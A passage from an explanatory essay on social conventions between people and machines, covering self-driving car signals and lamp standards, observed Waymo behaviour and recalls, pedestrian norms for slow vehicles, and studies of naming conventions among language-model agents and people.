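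People may also rely on a display too much. *External human–machine interfaces can be misleading*, a pedestrian simulator study cited in *TransCAVE-E* (2026), examines how trust in displays develops and how people misuse them. On a wide road, a correct signal can also mislead, because one car's message that it is stopping does not apply to the car in the next lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to investigate how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on such roads.

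A cyclist or the driver behind can also see a display intended for a pedestrian, and may think "go ahead" is meant for them. *eHMI for All* (2026) therefore tested external communication in virtual reality with drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians.

### Turquoise marker lamps

A common standard could solve the problem of each manufacturer having its own signal. The most advanced attempt at one uses turquoise lamps to show when a car is driving itself. The lamps do not show whether the car will stop, so a pedestrian who recognises the colour still has to work out what the car will do.

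Turquoise self-driving lamps spread in China before any standard defined their meaning. According to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026), Li Auto began using them in 2022, Mercedes a year later, and most Chinese brands followed. But the national lighting standard permitted only white, yellow, amber and red. Road users had also complained that the lamps were too bright, and some were at eye level.

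Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) dates the ban on the lamps to 27 July 2026 and says it applies to newly certified passenger cars. Hundreds of thousands of cars already had the lamps, and Carscoops reported that regulators had not yet decided what to do about those cars. On 20 October, the industry ministry published a draft revision of the lighting standard. According to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026), the draft prohibits the lamps on cars with Level 2 driver assistance. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise it all the time.

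Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, describes a draft US federal rule from October 2026 that would allow, but not require, vehicles to have four to eight cyan lamps to signal self-driving mode. The lamps would have to glow steadily, and only when nobody is expected to watch the road. The public has 30 days to comment once the notice appears in the Federal Register, and regulators will then decide whether to adopt a final rule.

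The same colour could therefore have conflicting meanings. On a Chinese car with Level 2 assistance, a turquoise lamp means a person should be supervising, while under the American draft it would mean nobody has to. A pedestrian who learned the first meaning might look for eye contact with a driver who isn't watching. Both drafts would limit the lamps to higher levels of automation, which would remove this conflict for new cars but not for the Chinese cars that already have the lamps.

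A United Nations group on vehicle lighting is also working on a standard for marker lamps on automated vehicles. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), the lamps would improve social acceptance, help the police enforce traffic rules and help emergency vehicles get through. The group's working draft from September requires any lamps fitted to be blue-green and to switch on automatically. It tentatively states that it does not prevent a ban on their use. An earlier position paper says that industry does not want the lamps to be compulsory, and raises safety and security concerns. According to GlobalAutoRegs, unresolved questions include whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic.

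Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie* reported in September 2026 that Mercedes was the first company allowed to test turquoise car lights in Germany, and that new rules would also cover the Czech Republic.

### Movement compared with displays

Braking has an advantage over any lamp because it makes crossing safer regardless of what the pedestrian believes. A lamp helps only if the pedestrian knows what it means and the car behaves accordingly. People also have long experience of cars slowing down, so a driverless car that brakes early and clearly can use a signal they already understand.

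Movement can be an ambiguous signal. A car may slow down because of a speed bump or a turn, and gentle braking is hard to see from far away. People also misread each other's movements. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) mention two people who keep stepping to the same side as they try to pass, until one stops and gestures to the other to go first. Their robot yielded to a person by slowing down and stopping, and also sent an explicit signal through a device the person wore.

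Experiments suggest that displays work best when the vehicle's movement also shows that it is yielding. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* reviews several studies in which a display made pedestrians feel safer under particular conditions, such as when the vehicle had stopped or was clearly slowing down. This finding concerns perceived rather than actual safety, but it gives little support to replacing clear braking with a display.

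Timing makes it harder to combine a display with braking. The same review reports that some pedestrians begin looking at the windscreen when the car is about 25 metres away, which leaves three seconds at 30 kilometres an hour, while others want information sooner. A display that lights up before the car brakes gives pedestrians more notice, but it briefly doesn't match the car's movement. Lighting it only once the car is braking avoids the mismatch but gives less notice to those who want it earlier.

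## Observations of driverless cars on public roads

In Yang and colleagues' pedestrian–vehicle game, both players knew the penalties and lost only points in a collision. On public roads, the people who encounter driverless cars never agreed to take part in a study, and researchers can only observe what happens. Their evidence comes from videos, news reports, recall filings and surveys.

### Pauses and small movements that people misread

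*The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines how self-driving cars yield. It uses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts filmed from the back seat. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the researchers studied the sequences in depth rather than covering more material. Choi reports in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* that the cars were Teslas and Waymos. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis.

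Video suits this question because other road users can't see a car's software either and have to judge it by its movements. A recording shows those movements and what people did next. If a driver sets off just after a driverless car pauses, for example, the driver probably took the pause as an offer to give way.

In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back seat apologises through the window: "Sorry, self-driving car!"

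The family and the car had each waited for the other, and then both went. People have good reason to think a car that stands beside them for 11 seconds is letting them cross. Brown's explanation is that the car didn't understand the family's signals. The footage fits this, but it can't show why the software started the car at that moment. The software may have missed the wave, or recognised it and responded 11 seconds too late.

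Another driverless car had the right of way at an intersection but let five others go first. Choi reports Brown's view that the other drivers had slowed down to offer the car its turn, and that it failed to respond to the timing. Such an offer lasts only a moment, so when the car didn't move, each driver presumably concluded that it was waiting and went.

Brown had found similar problems in an earlier collection of 93 videos. Most showed Tesla's driver-assistance system, and nine showed Google's self-driving cars. Vice describes a Google car that crept forward at a four-way stop, where every driver has to stop and take turns. Drivers who arrive at about the same time creep forward to claim the next turn, but the Google car moved so little that the other driver didn't notice. In another video, a driver took the gap between two self-driving cars at a red light as an invitation to merge, although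 the software was only keeping its usual distance.

Four-way stops are still difficult for driverless cars. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that drive up, stop and take a very long time to set off. When they do move, another car sometimes starts at the same moment, and they stop again. *Walking with Robots* (2026) also cites Brown's videos of cars that seem to be waiting for another car but start just as it does. This pattern resembles the two drivers on the unmarked road who keep swapping sides at the same time.

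Brown reported in The Conversation in 2024 that the cars most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. They stopped even when another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone was slightly out of place. Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses for the same research project, objects that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A stop intended as a neutral pause can confuse or obstruct other people.

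Driverless cars stop when something is unclear, regularly enough for other drivers to predict. This is not a convention, because the software stops the car whether or not anyone expects it to. People likewise loosen jar lids in hot water whatever their neighbours do.

The videos can't show how often any of this happens. People tend to upload drives in which something interesting occurs, and the researchers then look for the moments that go wrong. The sample is also tiny. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 18 hours of driving would cover 360 miles, whereas Waymo had driven 100 million miles without a driver by late 2025. Estimating the rate would require counting all the encounters, including the smooth ones. The companies could do this from their own records, but Brown complained that they publish little of their test data.

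### Waymo's change of style

For years, Waymo's cars were among the most polite on San Francisco's streets. If another driver reached a stop sign at the same time, the Waymo waited. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) collects accounts from local people who, by late 2025, were describing less polite driving. At a multilane four-way stop, one Waymo set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Police in nearby San Bruno pulled over another for an illegal U-turn. A Waymo also began to accelerate when a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had only just passed the front of the car on a crosswalk.

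Waymo confirmed that it had changed the driving style on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

Passengers had reasons to welcome the change. One regular customer had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and had avoided taking Waymos downtown. Users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also said that robotaxis failed to follow the unwritten etiquette of human drivers. Schreiber, however, preferred the old style, so changes that please passengers may be worse for the people in front of the car.

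In one of Ludwick's examples, two traffic rules conflict. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line, but they must not obstruct traffic either. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, people go round it, and Waymos now do the same. This is a convention when there is oncoming traffic, because it works only if the oncoming drivers expect it and leave room, and they could just as well expect the blocked driver to wait. If the road is empty, crossing the line is simply the way to get past.

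The size of the change, and its cause in other cities, are less certain. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* reports that some residents of Austin, Texas, also noticed bolder driving. One online commenter put the increase at 15 per cent without measuring it, and others guessed that the cars had picked up the habits of Austin's drivers. Ludwick's account instead suggests that the change came from Waymo's decisions, delivered through regular software updates, though local driving data may have influenced those decisions. Waymo also reports that its cars have 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This figure does not measure how boldly the cars drive, since a car could avoid nearly all crashes while giving way to everyone or to hardly anyone.

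### Going first because the car will stop

InsideEVs reports on a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas, an Austin driver, explained how to take advantage of a cautious Waymo at a stop sign: "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first". Rojas was confident that the car's safety mechanisms would stop it. In the earlier study that Vice describes, Brown had warned that a car which always slows down to avoid a collision could encourage drivers to cut it off.

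An invented example helps test whether the practice is a convention. A driver and a driverless car reach a stop sign together. Going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 0. If both wait, each has an even chance of going first a moment later, so that outcome is worth 1 to each. A collision is worth −50 to each. The driver's payoff is listed first.

| | Driverless car goes | Driverless car waits |
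|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | −50, −50 | 2, 0 |
| Driver waits | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If q is the probability that the car will wait, the driver does better by going when 2q − 50(1 − q) exceeds q, which means when q is above about 98 per cent. Rojas seems to have that much confidence that a Waymo will wait, which is more than most people would have in a stranger.

The driver going while the car waits is an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The alternative is for the car to go while the driver waits. But the car's side would get a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if the driver waited, so the practice fails Lewis's fourth clause. Sugden, who drops that clause, could still count it as a convention.

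Exploitation seems a better description of Rojas's behavior than convention. Rojas knows whose turn it is under the ordinary rule and goes anyway, relying on the car to avoid a crash. The expectations may also be one-sided, since Rojas expects the car to stop, but a car that brakes for any obstacle need not predict that people will cut in.

It is also unclear how many people cut in front of Waymos. Despite its headline, InsideEVs' article identifies only one driver who does. It mostly quotes people who find the cars timid and others who find them aggressive.

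Waymo can also end the practice by itself. A convention among people changes only after each of them revises their expectations of many others, but a company can alter every car in its fleet with one update. Suppose a driver has met 100 Waymos, all of which waited, and new software then makes the cars wait only 95 times in 100. Going first is no longer worth the risk, but a driver who simply counts past encounters, as in fictitious play, would need about 65 more, including about three in which the car did not wait, before the estimate fell below 98 per cent.

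Real drivers would probably learn faster, because one near miss makes more of an impression than one entry in a count. An assertive car would still brake to avoid a collision. But other drivers can't see which software version a car is running, so a habit that was safe last month may not be safe today.

### Horns, gestures and police direction

People clear up many misunderstandings on the road with a gesture, a glance or the horn. Brown wrote in The Conversation that driverless cars could do none of these things, and that basic problems were much more common because the cars kept misunderstanding what people intended.

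The meaning of a car horn depends on the situation. Drivers honk to mean "go" when the car in front doesn't move at a green light, and to reproach a driver who has just cut them off. Lewis thought that people who break a convention can expect reproach, so honking at a driverless car is some evidence that the driver expected the car to behave differently. It doesn't show whether the software predicts anything about the driver, or whether the car will respond.

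Police officers directing traffic rely on both law and convention. The law gives them the authority to overrule a traffic light, but drivers have to know what a raised palm or a sweep of the arm means. A driverless car must also work out who has that authority. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if someone who isn't an officer waves it through a red light.

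On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned intersections where people direct traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 vehicles, all of Waymo's driverless cars, and reports that they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites another report that gives the number as 3,871. According to the same report, Waymo had already installed an update for the problem with manual direction. This kind of recall changes the software, and the cars stay in service.

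A car that fails to stay stopped may have recognized the first signal and then misjudged when it ended. Waymo described a similar fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but in some circumstances they set off again before the bus had switched off the lights or pulled in the arm. A school bus gives a clear sign that the children have finished crossing, but when an officer's hand drops, drivers have to infer whether the order is over or the officer has only turned to face another lane.

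The recalls came days after California barred Waymo from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). According to The Machine Record, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a highway patrol car carrying out a traffic break. On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway service nationwide.

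In a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Police use it to clear debris or to slow traffic before it reaches an accident. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A person can evidently follow this signal without having learned it, because a police car swerving across the road with its lights on almost certainly means that drivers should not overtake. The Waymo tried to drive past, and the patrol car had to hold it back.

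The closed lanes have less to do with conventions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), Waymo explained that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. These errors in perceiving the road and ranking its dangers could occur with no other road user present.

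Observations of driverless cars show that a software update may fail to end a behaviour. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then changed the software to make this less likely, but within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

Recall filings are stronger evidence than videos because the company itself has to describe the defect to a regulator. But they too record failures without the number of successes, so they don't show how many times Waymos correctly obeyed a police officer.

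### Stand-offs between robotaxis

Driverless cars also get stuck with one another. In December 2025, a TikTok video showed three Waymos blocking a San Francisco street. Waymo confirmed to Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, that two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. Its staff then drove them back to the depot.

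Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that people resolve such moments with eye contact and body language, while driverless cars follow rigid rules and may hesitate when several of them meet. His explanation is plausible, but the video shows only the aftermath. The cars may have stayed where they were because they had collided rather than because each was waiting for the other.

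A video from November 2024 appears to show four Waymos failing to coordinate. Two were stuck behind a delivery van, and a third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, with the fourth behind it. Other blockages have simpler causes. In April 2024, six Waymos held up traffic at a freeway on-ramp until human drivers got out and moved some traffic cones.

Running the same software can make deadlock between cars more likely. Suppose two cars arrive together, and each waits three seconds, starts to move, and stops again if it sees the other start. They could repeat this forever. If one waited four seconds, the other would go first. Human drivers' reactions naturally differ, but identical cars need a random delay or a rule based on a visible difference, such as priority for the car going uphill.

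Cars from different makers are closer to agents that trained separately. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed three robotaxis, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox, facing one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, suggests that companies prepared their cars for erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. If each company has chosen its own way of breaking a tie, the result would be the same as when an agent that keeps right meets one that keeps left.

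A single video can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't show what each program was waiting for. The stand-offs among Waymos also show that cars from the same company can block one another. A better test would compare how often two cars from the same company and two from different companies get stuck on the same streets.

### What people expect of a slow vehicle in a crowd

Road users can fall back on traffic law when a convention fails, but airport terminals and shopping malls have no lanes or official rules for vehicles. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2021), Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues asked 116 people in the United States and Canada how a self-driving golf cart with a top speed of 9.5 miles an hour should behave in such places. The participants saw sketches of nine situations. About half imagined themselves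 as pedestrians and the rest as passengers on the cart.

In one sketch, the cart is stuck behind a pedestrian, with other people on one side and traffic pylons on the other. Most participants in the pedestrian's role said they would move out of the way, usually to the right, because they disliked having a cart behind them or feared it might hit them. Most in the passenger's role thought the cart should stay behind the pedestrian, and many explained that it should not rely on people moving. The two groups thus had different expectations, though the mismatch would not hurt anyone.

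People also preferred clear and cautious behaviour in other situations:

- They rated a cart that stopped or slowed for a crossing pedestrian as safer than one that swerved round them at the same speed.
- They felt safer when the cart followed a group of pedestrians than when it asked them to make way.
- If the cart did go first, they felt safer when it signalled. When it turned, they preferred flashing lights or a path projected on the floor to movement alone, which fits the findings on how displays affect pedestrians' sense of safety.
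- When a child was nearby, they thought a complete stop was both safer and more intelligent than steering round the child.

These answers describe preferences, which matter for Lewis's third and fourth clauses. They don't show that anyone conforms to a regularity, since few participants can have encountered such a cart. The survey also didn't include a cart with a human driver, so it can't show whether people want a driverless cart to behave differently. Golchoubian and colleagues acknowledge that a sketch conveys little of a cart's speed and size, and that the norms probably vary between cultures.

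The participants seem to have applied what they knew from the road. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, those in the pedestrian's role wanted the cart on the left significantly more often than on the right. The most common reason, given 37 times, was that faster vehicles overtake on the left. But some who chose the right also cited a traffic rule, that vehicles keep right, so designers told to follow the rules of the road would not know which side to choose for the cart. Lewis's example of the dropped telephone call has the same ambiguity.

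## Studies of how conventions spread

Conventions can spread to new situations, as when people expect a golf cart in a corridor to follow the rules of the road. They can also spread to new partners, as when someone who has agreed on a name with one colleague tries it with another, and to newcomers who gradually replace the people who began the practice. A convention may spread in one of these ways but not the others. For example, two friends can apply a private joke to new situations for years without anyone else learning it.

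### Names for new objects

When two people agree to call a tangram "the man", the name might belong to that figure alone, as a person's name does, or it might reflect a shared way of seeing such figures. If it reflects a shared way of seeing, the pair should also describe similar figures alike. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested these two possibilities with 151 pairs in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*.

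Each game used ten sets of three tangrams that looked alike. Each person first worked alone, typing descriptions of two figures from every set. The partners then played a reference game with the ten remaining figures, five of which appeared in all five blocks and five in only one. Afterwards they took turns describing the original 20 figures to each other, without feedback.

Although the partners had never discussed these 20 figures, their descriptions of them had become more alike. The increase in similarity was small, at 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1, and some of it may have come from writing for a partner instead of alone. If the names carried over, the increase should be larger in sets whose third figure had come up in every block. It seemed to be larger, with odds of about 16 to 1 in favour, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

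The more a new figure looked like one from the game, the more closely a person's description of it matched the one used in the game. This alone proves little, because anyone would describe similar figures in similar ways. But resemblance to a figure from the game also mattered more for the partners' agreement after they had played than before, which suggests that the game changed how they saw the figures. A machine that stores names one object at a time, as the models tested by Tan and colleagues seemed to do, would not show this effect.

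### Names for new partners

Using a name with a stranger is riskier than using it with a familiar partner, because the stranger may never have heard it. In a 1992 study, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds of a reference game, and speakers went back to long descriptions. A name can spread beyond the pair that first used it only if speakers sometimes use it with new listeners.

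Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, account for both facts with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which a learner holds beliefs at two levels, about each partner and about the community. The captioning network of 2020 treated its background language, Θ, as fixed while it learned one partner's usage, θi. Here the learner revises Θ as well:

P(Θ, θ1, …, θN | D) ∝ P(Θ) × the product, over the N partners, of P(Di | θi) P(θi | Θ)

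Each partner's record Di is direct evidence only about how that partner uses language. It affects beliefs about the community indirectly, through P(θi | Θ), the probability that a member of a community described by Θ would use language in the way θi describes.

Suppose a new employee hears a colleague call the monthly report "the brick". Either the word is common in the office and nine people in ten use it, or it is a quirk that only one in ten shares. Assume that people who have the word always use it and that the others never do. The employee initially gives the first possibility a 10 per cent chance, so the probability that any given colleague uses the word is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent.

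An employee is nine times as likely to meet a colleague who uses the word if it is common than if it is not. Hearing one colleague use it therefore raises the chance that it is common from 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that the next colleague uses it also rises to 50 per cent. If the same colleague says it twice more, these chances stay the same, because the employee already knew how that person talks. If two other colleagues say it instead, the combined evidence is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely if the word is common, and the chance that it is common rises to about 99 per cent. The table compares this learner with two simpler ones.

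| How the learner treats partners | Expectation about a fourth colleague after one has used the word three times | Expectation after three have used it once each |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every use equally, whoever the speaker | 89% | 89% |
| Keeps each partner entirely separate | 18% | 18% |
| Hierarchical | 50% | 89% |

To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 networks of four. Each person played a reference game with each of the other three in turn, for 16 trials per partner, using the same four tangrams throughout. Coloured avatars showed when a new partner had arrived.

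Descriptions got shorter as people played with the same partner and longer again when they changed partners, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous one. In simulations, a learner that counted every use equally did not return to longer descriptions when the partner changed, and one that kept partners separate did not improve from one partner to the next. Only the hierarchical learner produced both effects across a wide range of settings. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

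These results fit the model well, but other explanations could account for part of them. Everyone in a network had described the same four figures by the second game, so speakers may have shortened their first descriptions because they knew the new partner was familiar with the figures. People might also drift towards the most obvious names without any contact. Comparing members of the same network with members of different networks would show how much of the overlap came from within the group.

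### Naming games among language models

In a naming game, members of a population meet in random pairs and try to use the same name for something. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard computer version, in which each agent keeps a list of words and the speaker picks one from its list at random. If the hearer has the word too, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. The agents all end up with the same word, even though none of them sees the whole population.

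*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) replaced these simple agents with language models. In most of the experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt included a record of its last five encounters but no mention of a population. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on a single letter by round 15, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

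When the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. That rule alone would not produce agreement, because two agents who mismatch swap letters. Agreement depends on longer memories. According to *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), language models tend to choose whichever name dominates their memory. If 60 per cent of agents use M, a random sample of five encounters contains a majority of Ms 68 per cent of the time, so M's share rises to 68 per cent, then to 81, and so on.

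Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, even in models that showed no preference on their first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. They traced it in Llama 3.1 by comparing agents with mirror-image histories. Agents that had failed first with Q and then with M returned to Q 45 per cent of the time, while agents that had failed first with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time. Testing a single agent without a history would not reveal this difference.

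The bias makes it unclear whether the result is a convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a later study by Flint and colleagues, which simulated large populations using choice probabilities measured in four models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The paper concludes that such a regularity is not a norm, because repeated runs no longer lead to different outcomes. Lewis's fifth clause is easier to satisfy because it requires only a workable alternative. In some of these populations, the other word was also a stable equilibrium, although play never reached it from the usual starting point.

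### How many dissenters it takes

A small group that never gives way can sometimes overturn a settled convention. In a simple model, some committed agents always use a new name, while the others use whichever name most of their last five partners used. If 10 per cent of agents are committed, fewer than 1 per cent of the others will have met at least three of them in their last five encounters, and the new name hardly spreads. If 25 per cent are committed, about 10 per cent of the others will have met at least three and will switch, which brings the new name's share to 33 per cent. Then 20 per cent of the uncommitted agents find that most of their partners use the new name, and its share keeps growing until everyone uses it.

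In an experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found that this threshold was about 25 per cent. Among language models, Flint Ashery and colleagues found thresholds from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name was already in place. The lowest was a single agent in a population of 48, and the highest was 16 agents out of 24, a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the population with the lowest threshold had a memory of three encounters instead of five.

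Newer models don't match people closely either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate how large a minority was needed to change a convention in seven of them. The threshold was 20 per cent for two models and 30 per cent or more for five, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. In two other models no minority ever succeeded, and in another two no convention formed. Simulated populations of language models are therefore a poor guide to how many people it would take to change a human convention.

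*Who Is the Influencer?* tested mixed populations of models in games across seven model families. It found that the stronger model's name took over, apparently because larger models stick more firmly to the name most common in their memory.

### Coordination or recall

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models in the 2024 experiment developed conventions spontaneously. They argue that the simulation followed the naming game's rule of keeping only the matched word, which makes agreement trivial, and that the models may have read about such games. When Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules, most recognised a coordination game and replied that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that play would converge.

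*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), written by the original researchers, points out that the prompt describes a game with one partner. When they asked, every model they tested answered that it had a single opponent. Repeating the first successful name forever is a good strategy in that game, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. Recalling the textbook answer also would not explain why agents give up an established name when a committed minority uses another.

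The reply is a good answer to the claim that the models were reciting a known result, but it does not show that they would coordinate in a game unlike any in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing such a game to test this. Still, where an agent learned to repeat what works matters little to whether the outcome is a convention. People learn this too, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

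### Strategies that people learned from machines

None of these naming games included people. Researchers have studied transmission from machines to people mainly with puzzles, in which newcomers learn from earlier players.

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, built chains of eight players. Each player watched the previous one's route through a network of six points, then had 15 seconds to enter a route of eight moves through the same network. Moves gained or lost points, and people tended to avoid large losses even when these led to larger gains. In half of the 1,600 chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite tendency. The players didn't know whether they were watching a person or a program.

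On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm in a chain scored about 31 points more than players in all-human chains. The next person scored about 13 points more, which was not a significant difference, and later players had no advantage. People copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human route with the same score. They also copied less from people whose routes included large losses, so they seem to have been avoiding the losses rather than the machine.

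A machine's strategy lasted longer in a later experiment with 1,155 people. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach moves worth 400, which earned a maximum of 2,650 points over ten moves. Always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000.

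Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered this strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every later generation, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, people learned it but later lost it. Every network was new, so players had to understand the strategy rather than copy a route. In the later generations of the mixed populations, between 30 and 50 per cent of people described the strategy in writing.

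Several differences could explain why the strategy lasted in the later experiment but not in the 2022 one. In the later experiment, people saw the average scores of five earlier players and chose whom to learn from, and 87 per cent chose the highest scorer. In the 2022 chains, each person had a single predecessor, so one player who ignored the algorithm's route could end its influence. The later strategy was also a simple rule with a large advantage. In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, good strategies died out when they were hard to pass on or when agents could not tell which players were successful.

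People in these experiments learned a useful strategy rather than a convention, because accepting an early loss earns the same points whatever anyone else does. A test of conventions would need two codes that work equally well. Machines could teach one code to some groups and the other to the rest, and researchers could then replace the machines and the original members with newcomers. If each group kept its own code, the machines would have started a convention.

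### Chatbot words in human speech

Synonyms such as "mug" and "cup" often work equally well. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one word from each of several such pairs. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

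The chatbot's words thus spread to new objects and to an imagined new partner. The study did not test whether a real partner would have picked them up, or whether the participants still used them the next day. The participants may also have repeated the words out of habit, without expecting others to prefer them. That would satisfy Millikan's account of convention, which rests on copying, but not Lewis's.

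The same researchers looked for changes outside the laboratory in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation, with data up to April 2026. They first identified words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits human writing, such as "delve". To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

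In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above the expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. Education and business podcasts showed smaller increases in "delve", and sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. Speakers could also have picked up these words from other people or from written text, but the timing and the pattern across words make some influence from ChatGPT likely.

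The use of "delve" later fell, and by early 2026 it was 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it had become known as a sign of AI writing. Newer versions of ChatGPT also use the word less, so people may simply be copying it less because they see it less often. The podcast data are not enough to separate the two causes.

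ChatGPT changed how often people chose "delve" over other conventional words, but it did not create a new convention, because "delve" was already an English word with a settled meaning. Avoiding the word, like following a convention, depends on what others will think, but a speaker who avoids it is trying not to sound like a chatbot and doesn't need to match anyone.

A chatbot can also make a word seem more widely shared than it is. In the office example, hearing a word from three colleagues was strong evidence because each had learned it separately. If all three had picked it up from the same chatbot that morning, they would be little more than one source, but a listener who didn't know this would still conclude that the whole office used it. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, one speaker that always used the same word had far more influence when connected to many others than when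 placed at random. The word also reached agents that had never met that speaker.

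## Tests of whether a machine follows a convention

People can pick up a chatbot's words out of habit, so shared behaviour alone does not prove that a machine and its partners follow a convention. Take the Hanabi convention in which a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep it". A test would have to establish four things:

- **Common cases.** The agent plays the card after an ordinary colour hint.
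- **Rare cases.** It still does so when the hint comes at an unusual moment or concerns an unusual card.
- **Cause.** It plays the card because of the hint, and would have kept it after a rank hint.
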